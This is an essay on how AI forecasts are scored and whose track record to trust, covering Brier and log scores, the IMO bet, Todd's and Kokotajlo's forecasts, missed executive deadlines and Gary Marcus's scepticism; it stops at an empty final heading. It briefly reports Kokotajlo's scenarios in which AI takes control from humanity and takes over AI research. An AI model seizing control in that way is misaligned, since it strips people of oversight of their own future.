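# Track records in AI forecasting: what the dismissals of rapid progress teach about whom to trust

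## How predictions about AI are made, recorded and scored

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and with what consequences. It has been a subject of public argument since about 2022. Governments, investors and ordinary readers want to know how fast the technology is moving, and the people who offer answers disagree widely. Many forecasters, researchers and commentators expected slower progress than came, most visibly in mathematics and computer hacking. Several company leaders and enthusiasts predicted advances that did not arrive by the dates they gave, and each camp cites the other's failures.

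A *sceptic* is anyone who said publicly that AI progress would be slow, that it would stall, or that others were exaggerating it. *Moderate sceptics* accept that capabilities are rising quickly but doubt that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) or sudden social change is near. *Fast-progress forecasters* publicly predicted a quick rise. Two more terms come from research on forecasting. *Superforecasters* have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Organisers pick *domain experts* for their knowledge of the subject, not for any forecasting record.

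### Capability claims and impact claims

A capability claim is a prediction about what an AI system will be able to do. An example is the prediction that an AI will reach gold-medal level by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians.

An impact claim predicts what AI will change in the world, such as revenue, jobs, growth or damage from attacks. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that world economic output, adjusted for inflation, would in some year up to 2100 be more than 15% above the highest total for any earlier year. The question didn't mention AI, but the organisers used growth of that size as their test for AI that transforms the economy. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.75% and experts at 19%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with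 the Institute.

Claims about capabilities can usually be scored sooner than claims about growth. The Olympiad takes place every July, and the marks are out within days. Growth depends on firms, laws and customers as well as on software, and nobody will be able to settle the 115% question for decades unless the boom arrives first. Most of the record so far is therefore about capabilities.

### What makes a prediction checkable

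A checkable prediction has a date, a threshold, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether it came true. A bet between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, has all of these. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the chance each gave to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and work under its time limits. Christiano also wrote that losing would raise his probability of economy-transforming AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and that a silver or bronze would not change it.

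Whether forecasters were right about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) depends on which question they answered. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each reached gold level with an experimental model. On Manifold, a site where users trade play money on predictions, the market on the wager resolved yes, and Christiano agreed that it should. Another Manifold question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, resolved no, because the public could not yet use either model. At Polymarket, where people bet real money, the contract *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* was to be judged by two outside prize schemes, and its late trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent. The July results could not settle a 2021 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, because neither system was open-source.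 Yudkowsky had anticipated this problem when he noticed an open-source condition in an existing version of the challenge, and he restated his forecast as one about technical ability alone.

Question writers can define a vague idea with a list of tests or a named judge, and the 2022 tournament did both. It defined "advanced AI" as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (seeming human to a questioner who is trying to expose it as a machine), answer questions across many fields of expertise, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. For "artificial general intelligence", the test was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. A list can stay unmet because nobody trains the system on an old video game, and a judge can be eccentric or change the standard as the machines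 improve.

The claim that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is "hitting a wall" is nearly impossible to score because it gives no quantity or date. If results on some test flatten, the speaker can call that the wall. If they improve, the speaker can say that the gain came from a new training method or that the wall is a little further on. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists confident predictions of this kind among the things a responsible sceptic avoids. "Superintelligence is coming soon" has the same defect, because its speaker can keep repeating it however many years pass without superintelligence. Williams also distinguishes claims about the direction in which AI is heading from claims about speed and scale, which are much harder to get right. A forecaster who was right only about direction has therefore earned less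 credit.

A prediction that AI progress will hit a wall can be checked if it is stated in terms of the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes. An 80% horizon is shorter, and closer to what an employer would want to know. The best-known series comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and covers only certain software tasks. Williams reports that the 50% horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024. Someone who expects a wall could therefore put an 80% probability on the 50% horizon doubling less than once in the next twelve months.

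### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who called an event 10% likely may have been right even if it happened. The usual check is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. About a tenth of the events a forecaster called 10% likely should happen. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts, and few commentators on AI have that many on record. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

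Scoring rules put a number on each forecast instead. The *Brier score*, which dates from 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for total confidence in the wrong answer. The *log score* (1952) is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened: ln *p* if the event occurred, ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. A perfect log score is 0 and all others are negative, so −1 is better than −3. Some authors flip the sign.

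Both rules are what the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls "strictly proper": a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating exactly what she believes. For the Brier score, suppose she believes the probability is *p* and announces *x*. Her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*². Its slope in *x* is 2(*x* − *p*), which is zero only when *x* = *p*, so shading the number in either direction raises her expected penalty. Marking people right or wrong by which side of 50% they were on cannot separate two forecasts on the same side, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out. Much public argument about AI track records works this way, and treats forecasts of 2% and 45% as equally wrong when the event happens.

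In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table compares these forecasts with the two sides of the wager and a coin flip. It also gives the score each would have received if no AI had reached gold.

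| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Log score | Brier score if no gold | Log score if no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.8 | 0.0005 | −0.02 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.5 | 0.007 | −0.09 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | −2.5 | 0.006 | −0.08 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | −1.8 | 0.026 | −0.17 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.25 | −0.7 | 0.25 | −0.7 |

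All the forecasters here, including Yudkowsky, did worse than a coin flip. The superforecasters and the domain experts have similar Brier scores, both near the bad end of the scale. Their log scores differ by 1.3 because the domain experts gave the true outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

The two scores differ because the Brier score depends on the distance between forecast and outcome, and 2.3% and 8.6% are both far from 100%, while the log score depends on ratios. Had the superforecasters said 0.1%, their Brier score would have worsened only from 0.95 to just under 1, but their log score would have dropped from −3.8 to −6.9. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) explains. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper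 scoring rules* (2021), which deals with rare events, suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. By that reasoning, the log score is probably better for something like AI-assisted hacking, where a planner who hears 0.1% may skip precautions that 2% would have justified.

Christiano set the stakes of the bet using the base-2 log score. Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, while four years without one would earn Christiano about an eighth of a bit. Christiano called such updates slow going and wished for more bets.

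Another reason not to rely too heavily on one result is that luck can decide whether a threshold is met. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems the models solved happened to be no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond any system of the time. With a slightly different set of problems, models with the same abilities might have won silver instead of gold, and the forecasts would have scored very differently.

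### Baselines

A raw score is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because a forecaster can score well by predicting easy things, such as sunshine in the Sahara. Forecasting researchers therefore compare people's scores with those of simple mechanical rules. The most common rules are *no change* (tomorrow will be like today) and *trend extrapolation* (the recent rate of change will continue).

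On the Olympiad question, a strict no-change rule gives a probability of 0%, since no AI had won gold before. Because an AI then did, the rule's Brier score is 1 and its log penalty is infinite, so even the superforecasters beat it. Over a whole set of questions, however, the no-change rule tends to beat the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in its tournament failed to beat either rule, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that move slowly. In the 2024 forecasting competition VN1, surprisingly few entrants beat the no-change model, according to the practitioners' journal *Foresight* (2025). A commentator who answers "no" to every dramatic question will score well in most years, and readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the answers took any insight.

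When a quantity is changing fast, extrapolating its trend is usually a harder baseline to beat than assuming no change. Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours, and a forecaster predicts four hours a year later. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, which gives six and a half hours, and a four-month doubling time gives sixteen. If the result is ten hours, the forecaster was right to expect progress but still did worse than simple extrapolation. Because the trend depends on which past period is used to estimate it, scorers should fix that period beforehand. Sometimes there is no trend to extrapolate, as Christiano thought was the case for Olympiad problems in 2022.

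Where a betting market exists, its price is an even tougher baseline. ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting ability, gives entrants the market price on some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 did worse than they would have by copying that price. None did better after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### How a record misleads

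Four faults turn up again and again in published track records: vague wording, cherry-picked claims, self-grading, and counting linked questions as separate successes.

Vague wording causes trouble even when people have money at stake. The prediction-market column *Mantic Monday* describes how Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that might or might not have counted as one. Most news organisations at first avoided calling it a suit but later began to, and the voters who settle Polymarket's disputes switched sides several times before deciding on no. When a newspaper column makes a vague prediction about AI, there are no such voters, and the columnist decides afterwards what the wording meant.

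Forecasters can make their records look better by cherry-picking. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes a comparison that the mathematician Terence Tao drew when the Olympiad results came out: a team leader could make a school team look much stronger by submitting only the best answer to each problem, or by quietly withdrawing when nobody had solved anything. Tao was discussing AI test results, but a pundit who makes twenty predictions and links only to the two good ones is doing the same thing. This makes it valuable when forecasters volunteer their misses. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the company's gold, recalled in that announcement that in 2021 he had predicted a score of 30% on the MATH mathematics test by July 2025, and had thought everyone else too optimistic. Critics cherry-pick too. The 2.3% figure is famous because it was so bad, but it comes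 from one of 38 tournament questions that had resolved by 2025.

Both faults are worse when forecasters score their own predictions, because they also chose the wording and the examples. The remedy is to name an outside judge in advance or, failing that, to rely on the loser's concession, as when Christiano confirmed a result that went against him.

The least obvious fault is scoring linked questions as if they were independent. The sum of a forecaster's log scores measures how much probability they gave to everything that happened, but *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that this holds only if the events are independent. Suppose a sceptic gives 10% to an AI passing one mathematics test and 10% to its passing another, and it passes both. Scored as independent, the two misses add up to −4.6. If any system able to pass one test would also pass the other,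 the sceptic made only one miss, worth −2.3. A fast-progress forecaster who claims two victories from the same pair is double-counting in the same way. AI benchmarks are especially prone to this, since one new model can raise scores on many of them in a single week.

### The jumps in capability, 2025 to 2026

Most disputes over who was right come back to four events.

- July 2025: Olympiad gold. OpenAI's result was public by 19 July, as Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, recorded, and Google's followed two days later. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.
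- April 2026: Mythos Preview. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, announced this model and at first withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability.
- Autumn 2026: open problems in mathematics. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.
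- November 2026: the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

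## The case for trusting those who expected fast progress

Some people look back over 2022 to 2026 and conclude that readers should listen to those who expected rapid progress. They make this case only for a fairly small group of researchers and writers who, they argue, studied how computing power and training methods were improving, decided years ahead that AI would soon matter a great deal, and came closer to the truth than the experts and institutions that paid no attention. If members of that group now predict something outlandish, a reader may still doubt it, but shouldn't dismiss it without considering it.

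### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and in his judgement only slightly. His rule is that what company leaders say will happen in six months happens in six to 18 months.

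Todd counts himself among those who underestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. That August he joined LEAP, a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and made numerical forecasts.

| Measure | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
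|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

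He was clearly wrong about mathematics and programming, where he expected far slower progress than occurred. The other three results fell within his ranges or still could, and he thinks he may have been too optimistic only about revenue.

He gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 AI had been improving faster than before for about a year, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. He also misread how test scores rise. If a score doubles in a given period, going from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress later takes it from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds the same two points each time expects 12%. (The doubling has to stop as scores near 100%, but by then the test has little left to measure.)

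Nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank by December 2027, but OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such results. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

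"Almost everyone" is a slight overstatement. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's rule about company leaders also calls for caution, because he drew it from the same 18 months it describes, when progress was speeding up, and nobody has yet tested it on new promises.

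### Three habits behind a dismissal

Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist, has written about how he came to dismiss AI in 2015. He expected to hear about malaria nets at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Most of the conversations were instead about AI risk, and he wrote an article warning that the movement was being distracted by a technology that didn't exist.

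Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calls that judgement extremely obviously wrong. Among the people he met, Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the character of its model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They disagreed about the dangers then and still do, but they were all willing to believe that AI might improve quickly and change society. Matthews thinks his mistake was to rule that out. (He now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, so he isn't a neutral observer.) He traces the mistake to three habits of thought, none of them foolish.

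Matthews had waited for mainstream institutions to react. He reasoned that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. This is sensible when an institution has studied the question and has a strong incentive to get it right. An insurer pricing hurricane damage has decades of data and a financial reason to use them. Few institutions had either the data or the incentive for AI in 2015, so they would probably have been silent whether or not the technology was coming, which made their silence weak evidence. Specialists weren't much better placed to judge. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models surprised most experts as late as 2022 and 2023.

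Matthews had also treated futurism as unrigorous, and the historical record partly supports him. In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil. Luu recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that the futurists were generally wrong in both their reasoning and their results. Doubt is therefore a good starting point with an unfamiliar futurist. Matthews went wrong because he doubted the whole genre and so never weighed the particular argument. One speaker on the main panel in 2015 was Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI.

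Preferring present evidence to speculation is the hardest of these habits to fault. Matthews could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them. The case for an AI that could outwit people still rested on abstract reasoning and on extending trends. OpenAI had not been founded, and nobody had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Testing a machine is the right way to find out what it can do this year. But a ten-year forecast that counts only what already exists comes close to the no-change rule, which scores well until something changes. By the mid-2020s, the same habit was a reason to take rapid AI progress seriously, because everyone could see the evidence for it. Luu's own position is that when something is already happening, people who call it impossible are probably wrong.

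Matthews now trusts the people who predicted fast AI progress far more than he did, which he admits is "a blunt heuristic". He cites the AI forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions at the end of 2024 for 2025 were very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Spending was on course for $650–700 billion when Matthews wrote. He is still extremely sceptical of the group's talk of 30% annual economic growth, though he used to dismiss it outright.

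### The 2021 scenario

People who hold this view most often cite *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a blog post from August 2021, fifteen months before the release of ChatGPT. In it, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote an imaginary history of AI, one year at a time. He described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then took that year as given and described 2023, and so on to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from this history quickly.

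Most of the verdicts below for 2022 to 2024 come from two later assessments, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) and *Introducing AI 2027*. The second is a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who had by then joined Kokotajlo's next project.

| Year in the scenario | What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn large models into chatbots that are fun but erratic, and intellectuals call them shallow | Right |
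| 2023 | AI revenue can repay training costs within a year or so | Right, and hard to foresee in 2021 |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a much bigger model; the largest run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | Right, or close to it |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| 2024 | Hype fades and chatbots stop gaining users quickly | Wrong |
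| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong: few new plants could make AI chips, and none the most advanced |
| 2024 | AI-driven propaganda floods American social media | Did not materialise |
| 2024 | Kamala Harris wins the US presidency | Wrong |
| 2025 | AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | Happened in late 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers care less about size and let models work longer before answering | Right |
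| 2026 | AI assistants do lucrative work, investors pile in, and world growth doesn't speed up | Right so far |
| 2026 | Assistants learn their skills by playing video games | Mostly wrong |
| 2026 | The internet splits into ideological territories, each with its own software | Mostly wrong |

The 2025 evaluation graded 35 of Kokotajlo's claims about 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the exercise and relied mostly on intuition, so another judge might grade several claims differently. Claims about technology did better than claims about society, and where Kokotajlo misjudged AI capabilities, he tended to underestimate them. For example, he did not expect AI to master the game Diplomacy until 2025, but it had done so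 by 2022.

Many readers who expected powerful AI to be decades away found Kokotajlo's scenario through 2026 reasonable. He later pointed out that they had not seen that it led to an AI takeover. His unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking control from humanity, and he stopped writing because he found the takeover hard to describe. He thought the same trends that produced the chatbots and chip shortages led to the takeover. Readers who accept the scenario up to 2026 but reject the takeover have to explain which of those trends will stop.

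### The pace of "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published the sequel, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. The scenario describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research, with superintelligence following within about a year. The team presented this as a fast case. Alexander suggested reading it as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning that the team thought slower progress was about four times as likely as faster progress.

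The AI Futures Project has since compared its AI 2027 scenario with events. A pace of 100% means that a quantity is rising as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published in February, put the overall pace at about 65%. By August it had risen to 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). This means that sixteen months after the scenario was published, the world had reached the point the scenario reached after about 11 to 14 months, so it was about two to five months behind.

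The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario has scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. Forecasters in a separate survey also expected too much progress on this test, predicting 88% by December 2025, when the actual score was 81%. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario gives the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Todd reports that Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues say their biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI, which did not rise in the survey they chose to measure it. They also concede that, as far as anyone knows, China has not merged its AI companies into one national project, which it does by mid-2026 in the scenario.

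The headline figure depends heavily on the averaging method. In February the authors got 58–66% by averaging within categories first, but 75% (or 84%, using the median) by weighting all 15 predictions equally. They preferred the lower numbers because nearly half of the 15 were about computing power. In August they dropped the older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been much slower than predicted. Some of the apparent acceleration since February may therefore come from the change in which predictions were counted.

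The blog Second Thoughts raised a sharper objection. From 2027 onwards, the scenario is driven by AI speeding up its own development, and by the group's February estimate that speed-up was growing at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that he had since lowered his estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. He said the speed-up had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. That is a fair correction to the 17% figure, though it still leaves the world further from the point where the scenario's rapid acceleration begins.

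All these grades are self-assessments, but outsiders have reached broadly similar conclusions. In *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an unaffiliated consultant in Hamburg counted 27 of 53 tracked predictions from the scenario as confirmed, ahead or on track, but noted that most of the predictions about capabilities were running late. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which had contributed more cautious timelines to the original project, thought the story far-fetched. A year later, in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of its forecasters found many of the details "scarily close" to events, including a leading AI company contracting with the Pentagon and a model that became a strong hacker as a by-product of learning to code. The same forecaster warned that nobody can measure how much of a story came true. Marcus makes a related complaint in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, stressing that AI 2027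 is one conceivable scenario among many. Even if its early events resemble what happened, that doesn't show that the later ones will follow.

### The missed deadlines

Anyone who wants to reject this whole line of argument can point to the promises of famous people. The website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed. (The hit was Yudkowsky's side of the Olympiad bet.)

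The oldest of the four comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" and that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still could not find enough of them. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has since admitted his predictions about jobs were wrong. The employment figures settle his claim about impact, that the profession should stop recruiting, but not his claim about capability, that software would read scans better than radiologists by 2021.

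Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. No AI met that description by then. By March 2026 Musk was predicting AGI by the end of that year, and he had been predicting it "within the next year" for several years, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026).

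Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more guarded. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. Because he wrote "might", he could claim to have been right either way. The Ledger marks the prediction as missed. The AI Futures Project's review of 2025 is more mixed. It reports that general-purpose agents struggled to win users, but that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year by September.

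Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most precise deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Later public estimates at major companies were around 25–30%, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026). Intelligibberish complains that the claim shrank to cover only code at Anthropic once the time was up. Todd's rule would have given Amodei until September 2026, but whether AI was writing 90% of code by then depends on whose code is included and what counts as written by AI.

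Keenable's list is the most damaging evidence of this kind. Of its 44 failed predictions, made by 30 people, 42 were too optimistic. But the list exaggerates the imbalance because it includes a prediction only after its deadline has passed. Someone who said in 2024 that AI would not solve a famous mathematical problem before 2050 was wrong by 2026, but the list would not include that prediction until mid-century. Most of the errors Todd counts are of this sort, so the two records contradict each other less than they seem to.

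The list shows that Todd's rule fails outside the recent boom. In 2016 Musk promised a coast-to-coast autonomous drive for 2017, and in 2019 he promised a million robotaxis for 2020. Neither had happened after three times as long. It is also unclear how to apply the rule to longer forecasts. At Davos in January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Tripling that interval moves the deadline into the early 2030s, and almost any forecast would pass with that much leeway.

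### Money and hindsight

Company leaders also gain from being believed. A reader responding to Todd's 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, argued that investors practically require executives to name short timelines, and that nobody relies on tobacco companies to judge whether tobacco is safe. People who trust the forecasters of fast progress can accept most of that argument, because readers can correct for a bias when they know its direction. Todd's rule does this by accepting the direction of the executives' forecasts but discounting their dates. The case also doesn't rest on executives alone. Kokotajlo broke publicly with OpenAI in 2024 and has continued to predict fast progress as a critic of the industry. But outsiders have interests too. Alexander mentions that one member of the AI 2027 team works at a venture fund that invested early in Anthropic.

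A harder problem is that admirers may have picked the winners afterwards. Thousands of people make predictions about AI, and a few would look prophetic by luck. Yudkowsky won the Olympiad bet, but three of the 44 failures on Keenable's list are also his, including a 1999 forecast about molecular nanotechnology. Matthews praises Cotra for her forecasts about 2025, but she had earlier built an influential model that put the arrival of transformative AI around 2050. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten have since discussed why that estimate was so late. In a discussion of Matthews's essay, *The AI people have been right a lot*, one reader recalled thinking even that date was ludicrously optimistic. The reader now thinks the AI safety community was right about the speed of progress, but regards its views on risk as a separate debate.

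The proper way to judge forecasters is to score everything they have predicted. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, does this for its own predictions. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a respectable but far from perfect record. Nobody has done the same for commentators in general. A comment on *2025 in AI predictions* proposed a program to collect and grade every checkable claim by the hundred most prominent voices in AI, but for now readers have only the examples that each camp selects.

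Kokotajlo has a better answer than most to the charge of hindsight. In 2021 he invited anyone who later faulted his scenario to produce one of their own from that year that was equally detailed and more accurate. He was already known for that post when *AI 2027* appeared, so the newer scenario can't have been picked out afterward by someone searching old blogs for a lucky guess. Events have since moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which its authors considered fast. The predictions that set him apart have not yet been tested, since in that scenario AI takes over AI research in 2027 and becomes superintelligent around the turn of 2028.

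## The case that the sceptics were right about what matters

Some sceptics think the same years proved them right about what matters. They accept that test scores rose, but argue that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are still unreliable, that the gains on tests overstate how useful the models are, and that the boldest promises failed. A hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016 on Hinton's advice would now be short of them, and a company that planned for AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 would have planned badly. The sceptics kept asking what a system can be trusted to do unsupervised, which they say is what people mostly need to know.

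### What Gary Marcus believes

Marcus, the cognitive scientist who called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy", is the best-known holder of this view, which both admirers and critics often misstate. In late 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton associated him with the idea that superintelligence may never come and that language models are a passing folly. Marcus replied with a list of his actual views in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*.

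He wrote that AI is real and that he uses speech recognition and satellite navigation almost every day. In his view, language models are "wildly overrated", though programmers and students use them a lot, and they are already dangerous through deepfakes, propaganda, and discrimination in hiring and housing. He thinks artificial general intelligence will come, but not soon, and that it will take new ideas. He expects hybrid systems in which a language model is one tool among several.

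Marcus thinks a stupid machine can still be dangerous, which surprises people who cite him as a reason to relax. An army, for example, could choose targets with a system that makes things up. He would bet a lot of money that language models were reaching diminishing returns, but he wouldn't risk humanity's survival on it. In his view, even a 5% chance that he is wrong would justify preparing now, because a global treaty takes about a decade to negotiate.

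Marcus's technical argument distinguishes fixing an example from fixing a type of error. In 2020 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, failing at causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. Later models got those examples right. Marcus answered that the examples were probably in the training data by then, and that none of the underlying weaknesses had been "remotely robustly solved". He has a point, because a pupil who has memorised last year's exam hasn't necessarily learned the subject. But almost no evidence could count against the argument if every success is treated as a mere example and every failure as proof of the general weakness. New problems are a better test because their solutions can't have been in the training data. That was true of the 2025 Olympiad problems and of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge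 proved with Claude in November 2026, so Marcus's 2024 verdict on mathematical reasoning is now very hard to defend. There has been no equally clean test of psychological or physical reasoning.

Marcus also predicted in 2022 that making language models larger would eventually stop producing gains, and he thinks statements by industry insiders in late 2024 confirmed this. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of AI ability since 2023 and finds strong evidence that progress sped up on three, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single number. The acceleration seems to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a sudden jump in performance and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models.

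Both findings can be true, because reasoning models owe much of their advantage to a different kind of training, not to size alone. Marcus taught readers something useful when he argued that size would not be enough. But he also speculated about a five-year slowdown, which encouraged them to conclude that AI was about to slow down, and anyone who did was badly misled.

In an online discussion carried by the news site frontpage, a former admirer of Marcus argued that today's coding agents are the hybrid systems Marcus had called for. In these agents, a neural network proposes solutions, and ordinary software runs the code, checks the result and stores what the agent needs to remember. If so, Marcus was right about the design but misjudged how soon it would work.

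### Seven predictions for 2024

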